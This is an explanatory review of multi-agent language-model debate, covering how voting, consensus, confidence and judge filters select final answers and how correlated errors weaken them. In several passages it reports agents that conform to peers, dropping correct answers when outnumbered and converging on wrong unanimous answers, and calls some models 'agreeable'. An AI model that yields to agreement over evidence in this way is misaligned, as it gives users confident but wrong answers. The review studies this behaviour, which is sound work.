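# Agreement, confidence and majority voting as message filters in multi-agent LLM debate

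## How agents' messages become a final answer

Multi-agent debate uses several language models to produce one answer. Each running copy of a model is an agent. The agents work on the same question, read what the others wrote and revise their own answers, and then a rule or a further model determines the final answer. This requires more calls to the models but no extra training. The technique dates from 2023. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) counted 14 studies from that year, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, with a search that ended in July 2025. Most of these studies deal with general knowledge, mathematics or formal reasoning, where answers can be checked against a correct one.

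Anyone who builds a multi-agent debate system has to choose a filter, which is a rule for which of the agents' messages count and how much. A filter may determine which messages go on to the next reader, how much weight each one gets, or what the final answer is. A majority vote is a filter, and so is a rule that drops every message with a low confidence score.

In AI safety, "debate" also refers to a setup in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, either a human or a weaker model, who decides which side is right. Its purpose is oversight, since the judge has to supervise systems more capable than itself. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave one debater a true statement to defend and the other a false one, so half of the arguments defended a false statement by design. In collaborative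 debate, every agent tries to get the question right, and there may be no judge at all. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a paper on oversight, also distinguishes the two kinds. The distinction is not always sharp, because Motger and colleagues also count designs with an "angel" and a "devil" debater as multi-agent debate. Still, findings about judges in oversight debates do not automatically apply to collaborative ones. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose judges weaker than the debaters, while the builder of a collaborative system can pick the strongest model available.

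### A debate from start to finish

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024) described the basic protocol that many later designs build on. First, each agent answers the question alone. Then the program pastes the other agents' responses into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated response. This step can repeat for as many rounds as the designer chooses. If the agents still disagree at the end, the system returns the majority answer.

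In a test using copies of ChatGPT on arithmetic problems, a single agent got 67.0% right, a majority vote over independent answers got 75.0%, and debate got 81.8%. Later tests showed that exchanging messages does not automatically help. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five debate frameworks on nine benchmarks with four models. None of the five beat a single agent told to think step by step in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of benchmark and model.

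A message is everything one agent passes on: a proposed answer, the reasoning behind it, and sometimes a confidence score. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026), for example, each agent gave an argument, an answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 at every turn. The pool is the set of messages available on one question at one point in the debate.

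Here is an invented case, much easier than anything worth three agents. A tank holds 200 litres. It loses 10% of its contents on Monday and 10% of what remains on Tuesday. How much is left? The agents answer alone, and the pool looks like this:

| Agent | Reasoning | Proposed answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two losses of 10% make 20%. A fifth of 200 is 40. | 160 | 0.9 |
| B | 10% of 200 is 20, and the tank loses that twice. | 160 | 0.8 |
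| C | 180 litres remain after Monday. Tuesday's loss is 10% of 180, which is 18. | 162 | 0.7 |

The right answer is 162, so C is a correct minority: the outvoted agent is right and the majority is not.

Each agent then reads the other two messages. A may notice in C's reasoning that Tuesday's loss applies to 180 litres, and switch to 162. If B also switches, the debate has corrected both agents. But C may just as well give way to A and B because they agree with each other. Du and colleagues found their models rather "agreeable" and suggested that training on human feedback might be the reason.

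Suppose the system must answer from the table as it stands. A majority vote returns 160. A consensus rule returns nothing yet, because it waits until all agents, or a required share of them, give the same answer. (Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, complains that it is sometimes unclear whether two papers mean the same thing by consensus and majority voting.) An LLM judge, which is a language model that scores or chooses among other models' answers, may pick either 160 or 162, depending on whether it catches the mistake. Finally, the designer can give all three messages to an integrator, a model that reads them and writes the final answer itself, which can be a number that no agent proposed.

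Voting is the most common way to choose the final answer. Among 97 designs with an explicit rule for this, Motger and colleagues found majority voting in 46.4%, consensus in 20.6%, a judge weighing the arguments in 13.4%, numerical scoring in 10.3% and weighted voting in 5.2%. They add that researchers adopted the field's usual design "by convention rather than systematic comparison", so its popularity is poor evidence that it works best.

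### Where messages get lost

A bit of notation from Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, makes the losses easy to locate. Let x be the question and let R(i, t) be the set of responses from round t − 1 that agent i gets to see. One round of debate, D, turns these into the agent's new answer:

y(i, t) = D(x; R(i, t))

After T rounds a voting function V takes the answers of all N agents and returns one:

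final answer = V(y(1, T), …, y(N, T))

A designer can lose messages through R, through T or through V.

R covers what happens between rounds. If every agent sees every response, no messages are lost at this stage. In a sparse debate, each agent sees only some of the others' responses, and in a centralised one, a single agent reads all the responses and writes the update for the group. Other systems summarise the messages or delete some of them. In the tank example, a rule that forwards only the most popular answer would stop C's message from reaching A and B. Most published designs restrict messages very little at this stage. Of the 151 that Motger and colleagues analysed, 72.2% connect all agents to each other and 86.1% pass messages on word for word.

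T is the moment the debate stops. Stopping causes a different kind of loss, because the missing messages have not been written yet. Bilgin and colleagues tested a rule that ends the debate after any round in which more than half the agents agree. In the tank example, this rule stops the debate at once with the answer 160, and A never reads the message that could have corrected it. A rule requiring unanimity would let the debate continue, but it takes more computation. With many agents, unanimity may never come, so almost every system also has a fixed limit on rounds.

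At V, the final step, a vote counts only the proposed answers and ignores everything else in the messages. Neither C's explanation of why 160 is wrong nor A's explanation of why it is right affects the result. A judge or an integrator does receive the reasoning, but may not use it well.

### What the filters go by

Agreement is the easiest signal to compute, since a program only has to count matching answers. Majority voting and consensus both use it, as does the "stance entropy" rule of Bilgin and colleagues, which stops a debate once the answers have clustered closely enough.

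Confidence can come from the agent's own report (stated confidence) or from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. Stated confidence can be unreliable. Du and colleagues' agents gave different answers to questions they were unsure of, but reported high confidence in every answer when asked directly.

The remaining methods use an automated score, usually from an LLM judge or a separate model that verifies answers. Bilgin and colleagues' judge gave each argument 0 to 5 points on each of eight criteria, including factual grounding and logical structure. It then averaged the total scores of all agents supporting the same answer.

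Designers often combine these methods, for instance by weighting votes by confidence or calling in a judge only when the agents disagree. A combination can still choose the wrong answer. In the tank example, the wrong answer, 160, has both more votes and higher average confidence (0.85 against 0.7), so weighting votes by confidence still selects it.

How informative a signal is depends on which models produced the answers. Copies of one model share their training data and therefore many of their mistakes, so when two copies agree on 160, both may have made the same mistake. Most debates still use one model. Motger and colleagues found one-model debates in 81.5% of designs and debates between several different models in 27.8%, with some designs counted in both groups. Mixing models seems to help. When Zhang and colleagues let each agent draw its model at random from a varied set, all five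 of their frameworks improved. Du and colleagues tried ChatGPT and Bard together on 20 school maths problems. Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone 14 and the pair 17, although 20 problems is a very small test.

When a debate mixes different models, a confidence of 0.8 from one may not mean the same as 0.8 from another, and one strong agent can make the others unnecessary. Bilgin and colleagues left GPT-5-mini out of their mixed groups for roughly the second reason. Their other agents were all models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer, which is typical of this literature. Results from models this small are weak evidence of how current frontier models behave in a debate.

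### Why not pass everything on?

The plainest reason to filter messages is to reduce computation. When n agents all read each other's messages, every round involves n(n − 1) readings, or 6 for three agents and 42 for seven. Prompts also grow as the debate goes on, and Du and colleagues reported that their models had trouble fully processing the longer ones. Summarising the other agents' responses instead of pasting them in whole improved accuracy on arithmetic. Those models were from 2023 and had much shorter context windows than today's, so the accuracy gain may not hold for newer models, but the extra reading still requires more computation.

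Much of that reading is also repetitive. Once an agent has seen A's message, B's adds very little.

The more serious worry is that messages can make answers worse. When Du and colleagues' agents disagreed about an uncertain fact, such as where a computer scientist was born, they talked until they agreed on one version, which was not necessarily true. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, five copies of a small Qwen model reached 99% accuracy on arithmetic when the system took a vote on their first answers. After they had read each other's responses for three rounds, the vote was only 67% accurate. The exchange clearly turned correct answers into wrong ones, but accuracy alone cannot separate the effect of misleading messages from that of longer prompts.

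### The assumption behind most filters

Most filters choose which messages to drop based on the idea that a message should have more influence the more likely its answer is to be right. Agreement, confidence and judges' scores are different ways of estimating that likelihood.

Majority voting was used with single models before multi-agent debate. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 solutions to each problem from one model, discarded the reasoning and returned the most frequent answer, a method they called self-consistency. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to reach the same answer, while faulty ones tend to reach different answers. The method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school maths problems. Weighting each answer by the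 probability the model gave to its solution did no better than a plain count, at 74.1%, because the model rated its solutions as about equally likely.

Du and colleagues kept the majority vote but let agents read each other's responses first. *ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) then added confidence scores. Different models held a "round table" discussion in which each gave an answer, an explanation and a confidence score, and the scores weighted the final vote. By 2025, giving correct responses more influence than misleading ones had become an explicit design goal, and Choi and colleagues improved on standard debate with changes that did this.

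In an early example, Du and colleagues asked three agents to calculate 8 + 14 × 15 + 20 − 3 × 26. The agents first answered 236, −214 and 210, but after reading each other's work, all three gave the correct answer, 160. Because all the first answers were wrong, no filter could have found the correct one by choosing among them, and a filter that dropped every message with a wrong answer would have left the agents with nothing to read.

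A filter raises two separate questions. The first is whether its signal finds correct answers. Comparing the signal with an answer key can show how often the majority is right, whether confident agents are right more often than hesitant ones, and whether a judge can spot a correct minority. The second is whether correctness is the right target at all, since a message is passed on to help whoever reads it.

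In the tank example, a message with a wrong answer can still help. Suppose C had reasoned as before but slipped in the last subtraction, writing 180 − 18 = 172. All three answers would then be wrong, making this an all-wrong pool. But C's message would still contain the step that A and B missed, and a reader who redid the subtraction would get 162. *Wrong but Useful* (Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of help as a message's trajectory value, which is the integrator's chance of answering correctly with the message minus its chance without it. A filter that recognised correct answers perfectly would give all three messages the same score, so its scores would provide no reason to keep C's.

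## Taking the majority answer

The case for voting rests on the Condorcet jury theorem, which dates from 1785 and concerns groups choosing between two options. Take an odd number N of voters, each right with probability p. Their mistakes are independent, meaning that knowing one voter is wrong does not help to predict whether another is. The majority is then right with probability

P = Σ C(N, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(N − k), summed over k from (N + 1)/2 to N

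where C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of N. For five agents that are each right 70% of the time, exactly three are right with probability 0.309, exactly four with probability 0.360, and all five with probability 0.168. That adds up to 0.837, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. Three such agents would reach 78% and eleven would reach 92%. Weak agents get the opposite result: if each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time.

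The 84% is an average over close and lopsided votes. Under the same assumptions, a majority that leads by d votes is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d). *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) applies this formula to AI advice. At p = 0.7, a 5–0 majority is right 99% of the time and a 4–1 majority is right 93% of the time. A 3–2 majority is right 70% of the time, which is no better than asking one agent.

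Most questions in a debate have more than two possible answers, which usually helps the majority vote. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that with many copies of one model, the vote settles on the answer that model gives most often. The correct answer can therefore win even if the model gives it only 40% of the time, provided its wrong answers are spread across many alternatives. Choi and colleagues proved a similar guarantee, but it requires more than K/Δ² agents, where K is the number of possible answers and Δ is the right answer's lead in probability over the runner-up. With four options and a lead of 0.2, that means more than 100 agents, so the guarantee does not cover a debate among five.

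### When agents make the same mistakes

The independence assumption fails even for copies of one model sampled separately, because some questions are harder for that model than others. Suppose a model averages 70% on each of two sets of two-option questions. In the first set, it has a 70% chance of being right on every question, and a majority vote of five copies reaches 84%. In the second set, it always gets half the questions right and has a 40% chance on each of the rest. Five copies then reach 66%, which is worse than one copy, and adding more copies lowers the result towards 50%. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) states the general rule that, as the number of copies grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

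A popular way to express the damage is the effective sample size. If r is the average correlation between two agents' errors, N agents are worth

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. For five agents and r = 0.5 this is 5/3, or about 1.7. More agents hardly help, because N_eff can never exceed 1/r, which here is 2. Even at a correlation of 0.1, a committee of a thousand is worth about ten independent members, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out.

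*Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula for the average of N unbiased estimates with the same variance σ² and the same correlation r between every pair. The variance of that average is σ²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N, which is what N_eff independent estimates would give. A majority vote can behave differently. In the second set of questions above, r is about 0.43 and the formula gives 1.8 effective agents, which suggests a small gain over one agent, but the vote did worse than one agent. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) explains why this can happen with three voters. The majority's accuracy depends partly on how often all three are right together, and correlations between pairs do not determine that. N_eff is therefore a reasonable guide to a group's redundancy, but it cannot predict how accurate the group's vote will be.

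Using different models helps less than one might hope, because their errors are still correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine LLM judges, making them equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. Better models may not help either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree with each other when both were wrong.

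*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so when the vote was wrong, at least one model almost always had the right answer.

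Designers can try to make the voters' mistakes less alike, but the results so far are modest. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) ran one model in three ways, each with different context, to classify speakers at council meetings. The three versions were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected groups of models for diversity and got fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, but on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro the improvement was less than one question in a hundred. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving each voter a different strategy for competition mathematics did not work.

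### Debate as a process of counting

All of this concerns answers that agents give alone. Choi and colleagues built a simple model to analyse whether agents should read each other's messages before voting.

In the model, each agent holds a positive number, called a belief count, for each possible answer. The probability that it gives a particular answer is that answer's share of the total count. (Formally, the counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. The agent draws a set of probabilities from that distribution, then draws its answer from those probabilities.) In each round, the agent reads the answers from the previous round, including its own, and the only effect is that an answer's count goes up by one each time that answer appears.

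Suppose three identical agents all see each other's answers, and each starts with a count of 2 for the right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Each agent's belief in the right answer, meaning that answer's share of its counts, is 2/3. One round can go four ways:

| Right answers among the three | Probability | New counts | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/27 | (2, 4) | 1/3 |
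| 1 | 6/27 | (3, 3) | 1/2 |
| 2 | 12/27 | (4, 2) | 2/3 |
| 3 | 8/27 | (5, 1) | 5/6 |

Multiplying each new belief by its probability and adding the results gives 2/3 again. A quicker way is to average the counts. Each of the three answers is right with probability 2/3, so on average the agent adds 2 to the right count and 1 to the wrong count. This turns (2, 1) into (4, 2), which has the same ratio.

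The general proof takes one line. Let p be the current belief, S the total of the counts and n the number of answers the agent reads. The right answer's count is pS, and on average it grows by np. The expected new belief is

(pS + np) / (S + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. Any single debate can move towards the truth or away from it, but these movements cancel out over many debates.

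Choi and colleagues conclude that voting accounts for essentially all of the benefit of multi-agent debate. Their theorem is about individual belief, though, and in the same example one round of debate makes the majority vote slightly less accurate. The majority of the three agents is right 74.1% of the time before they read anything and 72.4% of the time after one round, although each agent is still right 2/3 of the time on average. The vote gets worse because all three agents now share the same updated counts and lean the same way, so their votes are no longer independent.

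The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all see each other satisfy this condition, and so do agents that read no others. Choi and colleagues show that the condition can fail when agents are arranged in a line or a ring and see only their neighbours. For a mixed group, they prove a weaker result about the group's pooled belief, which holds if every agent sees every other and all have the same total count.

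### Voting against debate in experiments

Choi and colleagues then compared the two methods on seven tasks with 100 to 300 questions each, using five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or of Llama-3.1-8B. These are the Qwen results in per cent. The third column is calculated by applying the jury formula to the accuracy of one agent and is not from the experiment.

| Task | One agent | Vote if mistakes were independent | Actual vote | Vote after two rounds of debate |
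|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 95 | 99.0 | 76.0 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 87.1 | 98 | 94.0 | 88.7 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 93 | 79.4 | 80.5 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 48 | 54.0 | 55.6 |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 78.8 | 93 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| Commonsense questions | 81.5 | 95 | 83.0 | 85.7 |
| Picking the more helpful or harmless reply | 47.7 | 46 | 48.7 | 49.7 |

On medical questions, a vote among five agents scored less than one point higher than a single agent, whereas independent agents would have gained about 14 points. When this model gets a medical question wrong, it tends to get it wrong every time. On arithmetic, the vote did better than predicted for independent agents, probably because wrong answers differ from one another, so the right answer can win with only two votes.

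Plain voting averages 76.9% over all seven tasks, against 73.8% for debate, but arithmetic accounts for the whole difference. Without arithmetic, the averages are 73.2% for voting and 73.4% for debate. Where debate led on other tasks, the margin was under three points, which is small for samples of this size. Voting has a firmer lead with Llama, at 72.4% against 69.9% for the best debate design. It is therefore fair to conclude that debate adds little to voting, but the stronger claim that voting beats debate holds mainly for mathematics with small models.

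The pattern held in smaller tests with stronger models. Five copies of Qwen2.5-32B reached 94.3% on school maths by voting and at most 94.0% by debate. With three GPT-4 agents, voting beat debate by about a point on arithmetic but trailed it by less than a point on commonsense questions.

The martingale seems to describe these debates better on commonsense questions than on formal logic. Choi and colleagues call the agents' average accuracy from round to round "essentially flat", which is right for commonsense questions, where Qwen went from 82.3% to 83.4% over five rounds. On formal logic, however, its accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5%, which looks like debate steadily made the answers worse.

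The method used to extract answers can change whether voting or debate scores higher. On school maths, Choi and colleagues asked agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, and voting beat debate by 94.0% to 88.7%. When they extracted the answers with an earlier paper's rules instead, debate won by 75.3% to 67.0%, because those rules missed many correct answers. Some reported advantages of debate may therefore come from agents formatting their answers more tidily after a round of discussion.

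Later comparisons are mixed. Nguyen and colleagues tested four small models on six tasks, and standard debate had the higher average with two of them and voting with the other two. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four debating agents with a vote over 20 separate answers, giving both methods a similar computing budget. Debate had the higher average with both models, scoring 74.8% against 71.6% with Qwen3-4B and 60.1% against 58.2% with OLMo-3-7B. Without one set of 60 questions on morality, the Qwen lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8.

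### A theorem in favour of debate

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach the opposite conclusion from Choi and colleagues. Hu, Tan and colleagues find that, under their assumptions, the answer after a debate is right more often than a majority vote on the first answers.

In their model, an agent's response depends on its understanding of the task, which they call a latent concept. One concept is the true one. An agent that reads other responses in effect estimates how likely each response would be under each concept, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. Responses can therefore differ in how strongly they shift the agent's belief, as well as in which concept they favor.

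The tank example from earlier shows the difference. Under the true concept, Tuesday's loss applies to what is left after Monday, and under the false one, both losses apply to the original 200 litres. Suppose a reader starts with even odds on the two concepts. A's and B's short messages are each twice as likely under the false concept, but C's explanation that 180 litres remain after Monday is nine times as likely under the true one. The odds for the true concept become 9 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 2.25 to 1, and the reader sides with C. In the counting model, the two votes for 160 litres outweigh the one for 162, however good C's explanation is.

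Hu and colleagues assume that:

- the true concept leads to the right answer more often than any other concept does;
- the task itself is more likely under the true concept, so every reader gets a push in the right direction;
- no agent rules out any concept from the start;
- responses are independent once the concept is fixed;
- at least one of the first responses fits the true concept better than any other.

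Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that the two theorems are compatible. They describe a neutral regime, in which identical agents only mix their answers, and a corrective one, in which a good first response (a "correct seed") pulls the others along. This is mostly right, but a seed is not enough by itself. Choi and colleagues' model also contains right answers from the start, and each adds one to a count, just as a wrong answer does. The theorems differ because Hu and colleagues assume that agents can recognise a good argument, an ability that Choi and colleagues leave out of their model.

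The proof also has a gap. Hu and colleagues bound the accuracy of the first vote by the average accuracy of a single agent plus a small error term, which they expect to become negligible in large groups. But this term is the accuracy gained by voting, which can be large. For five independent agents that are each right 70% of the time, it is 14 percentage points, and it grows towards 30 as agents are added. The argument supports the claim that debate can make individual agents more accurate, but whether they improve by more than a vote would have gained remains open.

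Their experiments are more favourable to debate than those of Choi and colleagues. In most tasks, seven copies of a model judged which of two responses was better. Debate beat the vote in 15 of 22 combinations of model and task, lost in six and tied in one, although many differences were within the margin of error. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model they tested, did better with debate on all six tasks, rising from 77.8% to 81.8% on LLMBar, a test of judging how well responses follow instructions. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 81.8% to 74.0% on questions about sports. Debate plausibly suits models that can tell a good argument from a bad one, but results from one strong model are weak evidence for that.

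### What a count leaves out

Zhao and colleagues tested directly whether readers respond to more than the number of votes. They took reasoning from right and wrong messages, deleted every stated answer, matched the texts in length and showed them to a model working on the same question. The correct reasoning made the model favour the right answer more than the wrong reasoning did, for both models on both sets of questions. If messages worked only as votes, the two kinds of text would have had the same effect. The smallest of the four average effects multiplied the odds of the right answer against another answer by about seven.

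So the counting model is a useful baseline but an incomplete account of how reading messages affects agents. It also fits some models better than others. Zhao and colleagues found no gain from interaction with Qwen2.5-3B, as the martingale predicts, but a lasting gain with the newer Qwen3-4B. Other researchers have extended the counting model with factors that might shift agents towards the right answer. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds the agent's own critique of what it has read, and *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) adds a confidence score that tends to be higher for right answers.

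The counting model's most important omission for choosing a filter is that a wrong answer can come with a useful argument. In the all-wrong pool from the tank example, the answers are 160, 160 and 172, and C's only mistake was in the last subtraction. If a reader starts with counts of 2 for 162 and 1 for everything else, their belief in 162 drops from 2/3 to 1/3, because none of the three messages adds to its count. In the counting model, every all-wrong pool lowers belief in the correct answer, whatever the messages contain, but real readers sometimes correct a unanimous mistake. Hu and colleagues' model can represent C's message because it defines a good response by how well the whole text fits the true concept, so a response with a wrong final number can still qualify.

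A vote also discards information that would be easy to keep. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) sampled 128 answers per question from a small Qwen model and divided them into 16 groups, each with one vote. A plain majority of the groups was right on 40.7% of MMLU-Pro questions. Giving more weight to groups whose members agreed with each other, and passing the remaining weight to groups with similar reasoning, raised this to 42.2%. The gain was small, but even a perfect choice among the 16 votes would have scored only 44.7%.

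### When a plain vote is enough

A plain vote is a sensible default when a program can reliably tell which answers match, the agents are about equally good, and their wrong answers tend to differ. The clearest case is arithmetic with several copies of one model. The vote should use the answers agents gave before reading each other's, unless a test on similar questions shows that discussion helps. Any more elaborate filter should be compared with a plain vote that uses the same amount of compute.

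To find out whether the vote is failing, a designer needs a few hundred questions with known answers and a record of every agent's first answer. The designer can first compare the vote's accuracy with the best single agent's, then check how accuracy changes with the number of agents. The first comparison matters because a group like the 15 models on Colombian law would do better without its weaker members. In the second, if seven agents do no better than three, they are probably repeating the same mistakes.

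The same record shows how much a better rule could gain. Zhao and colleagues divide the questions into those where the vote is right, those where it is wrong but some agent is right, and those where every agent is wrong. A replacement for the vote can gain on the last two groups and lose on the first:

gain = (correct minorities recovered) + (all-wrong pools corrected) − (right majorities overturned)

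Suppose that on 200 questions the majority is right on 150, only a minority is right on 20, and every agent is wrong on 30. A new rule that recovers 8 of the 20, corrects 2 of the 30 and gets 6 of the 150 wrong gains 4 questions, or two percentage points. If it gets 12 of the 150 wrong instead, it does worse than the vote, even though it overturns only 8% of the correct majorities. Zhao and colleagues saw this happen with OLMo on a set of competition maths problems. All four groups of agents finished below their initial vote, even though a correct minority was available on 3% to 6% of the questions.

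## Deciding whether agreement is a reason to stop

Many debates stop when enough agents agree, and a common threshold is more than two thirds of them. *Belief-Calibrated Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking for Complex NLP Tasks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) adds a second condition. An agent's "belief" is the probability it assigned to its own answer, and the agreeing agents must hold more than 80% of the group's total belief. Suppose five of seven agents give one answer with an average belief of 0.6, and the other two give another with an average of 0.4. The five are 71% of the agents, which meets the first condition, but they hold only 3.0 of the 3.8 total belief, or 79%, so the debate continues. The second condition is easier to meet when only one agent disagrees. If six agents each have a belief of 0.5 and the dissenter has 0.7, the six hold 81% of the total, so the debate stops even though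 the dissenter is the most confident agent.

### How often agents agree on a wrong answer

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran debates between Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B on MMLU-Pro questions from eight subjects. Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer three times. The agents ended up unanimous on 4,020 of 4,158 test questions, but 586 of those answers (15%) were wrong.

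Debates were more likely to end in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer when the agents had disagreed at first. This happened on 5% of the 2,195 questions where all three agents agreed before reading each other, and on 24% of the 1,963 questions where they first disagreed, ranging from 12% in mathematics to 35% in law. Disputed questions are harder, so this gap does not prove that debate caused the errors. But a rule that stops at consensus treats initial agreement and agreement reached during debate the same way.

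The same pattern appears on medical exam questions. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) studied a system that draws eight answers from Qwen3-8B and looks up documents between rounds if the answers differ. When all eight agreed at once, they were wrong 13.4% of the time. When they did not agree until the fourth round, they were wrong 58.2% of the time. Even immediate agreement was unreliable on a set of expert-level questions, where 79% of the immediate unanimous answers were wrong.

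In this system, agreement at the end of a debate was barely better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.512, where 0.5 is guessing. This is because the system stops a debate once all the agents agree, so almost every finished debate gets the same agreement score. Agreement in the first round did better, with an AUROC of 0.677.

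A designer can also let the debate stop at consensus without accepting the answer. Wang, Xie and colleagues had each agent state a probability for every option and averaged these across agents. Suppose the system accepts a unanimous answer only if its average probability is at least 0.95, and sends the rest to a person. On their questions, this rule catches 79% of the wrong unanimous answers but also sends 27% of the right ones for review. Errors among the accepted answers fall from 15% to about 5%, and a person reviews about a third of all unanimous answers. A more elaborate method, which gives the reviewer a shortlist of plausible options, caught 82% of the wrong answers and sent 32% of the right ones for review.

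### Consensus compared with voting

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) compared seven decision rules on six sets of questions, keeping everything else about the debate the same. Three of the rules required consensus, and four used different kinds of vote. The vote was a separate ballot in which each agent saw a list of the final answers and picked one. This differs from counting the answers agents proposed, because an agent can vote for another agent's solution.

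Voting did 13.2% better than consensus on reasoning tasks, while consensus did 2.8% better on knowledge tasks. Debates averaged 1.42 rounds under consensus and 3.38 under voting. Adding more rounds before the vote lowered accuracy, so the extra discussion does not explain why voting did better. More likely, a consensus rule lets agents accept the first decent draft, while a reasoning error usually shows up only when another agent works the problem separately. Having every agent write its own draft before the discussion raised scores by up to 3.3%, which fits this explanation. The main comparison used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and the advantage of consensus on knowledge tasks is small enough that it may not carry over to other models.

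### Where agreement comes from

Agents can agree on a wrong answer because they read the same evidence or make the same mistake, or because some of them gave in to the others. The final answers look the same in all three cases, but the transcripts usually differ.

Shared evidence is the easiest to miss, because every agent can reason correctly. If all three agents in the tank example had read a note saying that the tank loses 20 litres a day, they would all answer 160 with correct arithmetic. Their explanations in the transcript would be worded differently but would all rely on that note. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read a shared feed accepted a rumour more than half the time under majority voting. A judge with access to the original material did not bring the figure below half. The paper suggests recording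 which evidence supports each conclusion and which connections an agent added itself, so that later readers can recognise a repeated inference.

Models that share a mistake tend to make it in their first answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested four models from different families on 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and examined all six cases in which the four agreed on an answer that was marked wrong. In two cases the answer was right, but the grading program had failed to recognise it. In the other four, the error came from a convention or rule of thumb that all the models had applied. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes three agents that read the same software specification and all got the byte order wrong. A stronger agent that had not seen their discussion found the error.

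Comparing the agents' reasons helps a little. Wang, Wang and Yang expected agents that know an answer to give matching reasons, and agents that share a misconception to invent different ones. On unanimous medical answers, matching reasons did predict correctness, but with an AUROC of only 0.587. The signal may be weak because models that share a false assumption can also give matching reasons for a wrong answer, as in the GPQA cases.

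Looking for evidence against the agreed answer worked better. The system searched for documents that supported other options and asked all eight agents again. The majority answer changed in only 14.0% to 26.5% of the cases where it was wrong, depending on the test, and in 3.3% to 5.5% of the cases where it was right. Telling the agents to play devil's advocate, without new documents, changed none of the 746 unanimous answers.

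### Agents that give way

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested whether agents abandon right answers after reading other agents' answers. They formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in all ten combinations. Each group debated 100 questions per task for two rounds, and they repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

After the debate, the majority vote was less accurate in all ten groups on commonsense questions, in seven on MMLU (a broad set of exam questions) and in four on school maths. The average change in accuracy was −3.4 percentage points on commonsense questions, −3.4 on MMLU and +0.3 on school maths. Many individual changes are within sampling error, but some are large. For example, the majority-vote accuracy of one Llama agent and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0% on MMLU.

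More agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to drop a right answer when no other agent shared it. Agents that had held out in the first round of debate were more likely to give way in the second. Wynn and colleagues also told the agents that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers, but this did not reduce the switches from right to wrong, and in many cases they became more frequent.

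An agent can be right to give up its answer when two others agree on a different one, but the second vote adds less evidence than it appears to because agents' errors are usually correlated.

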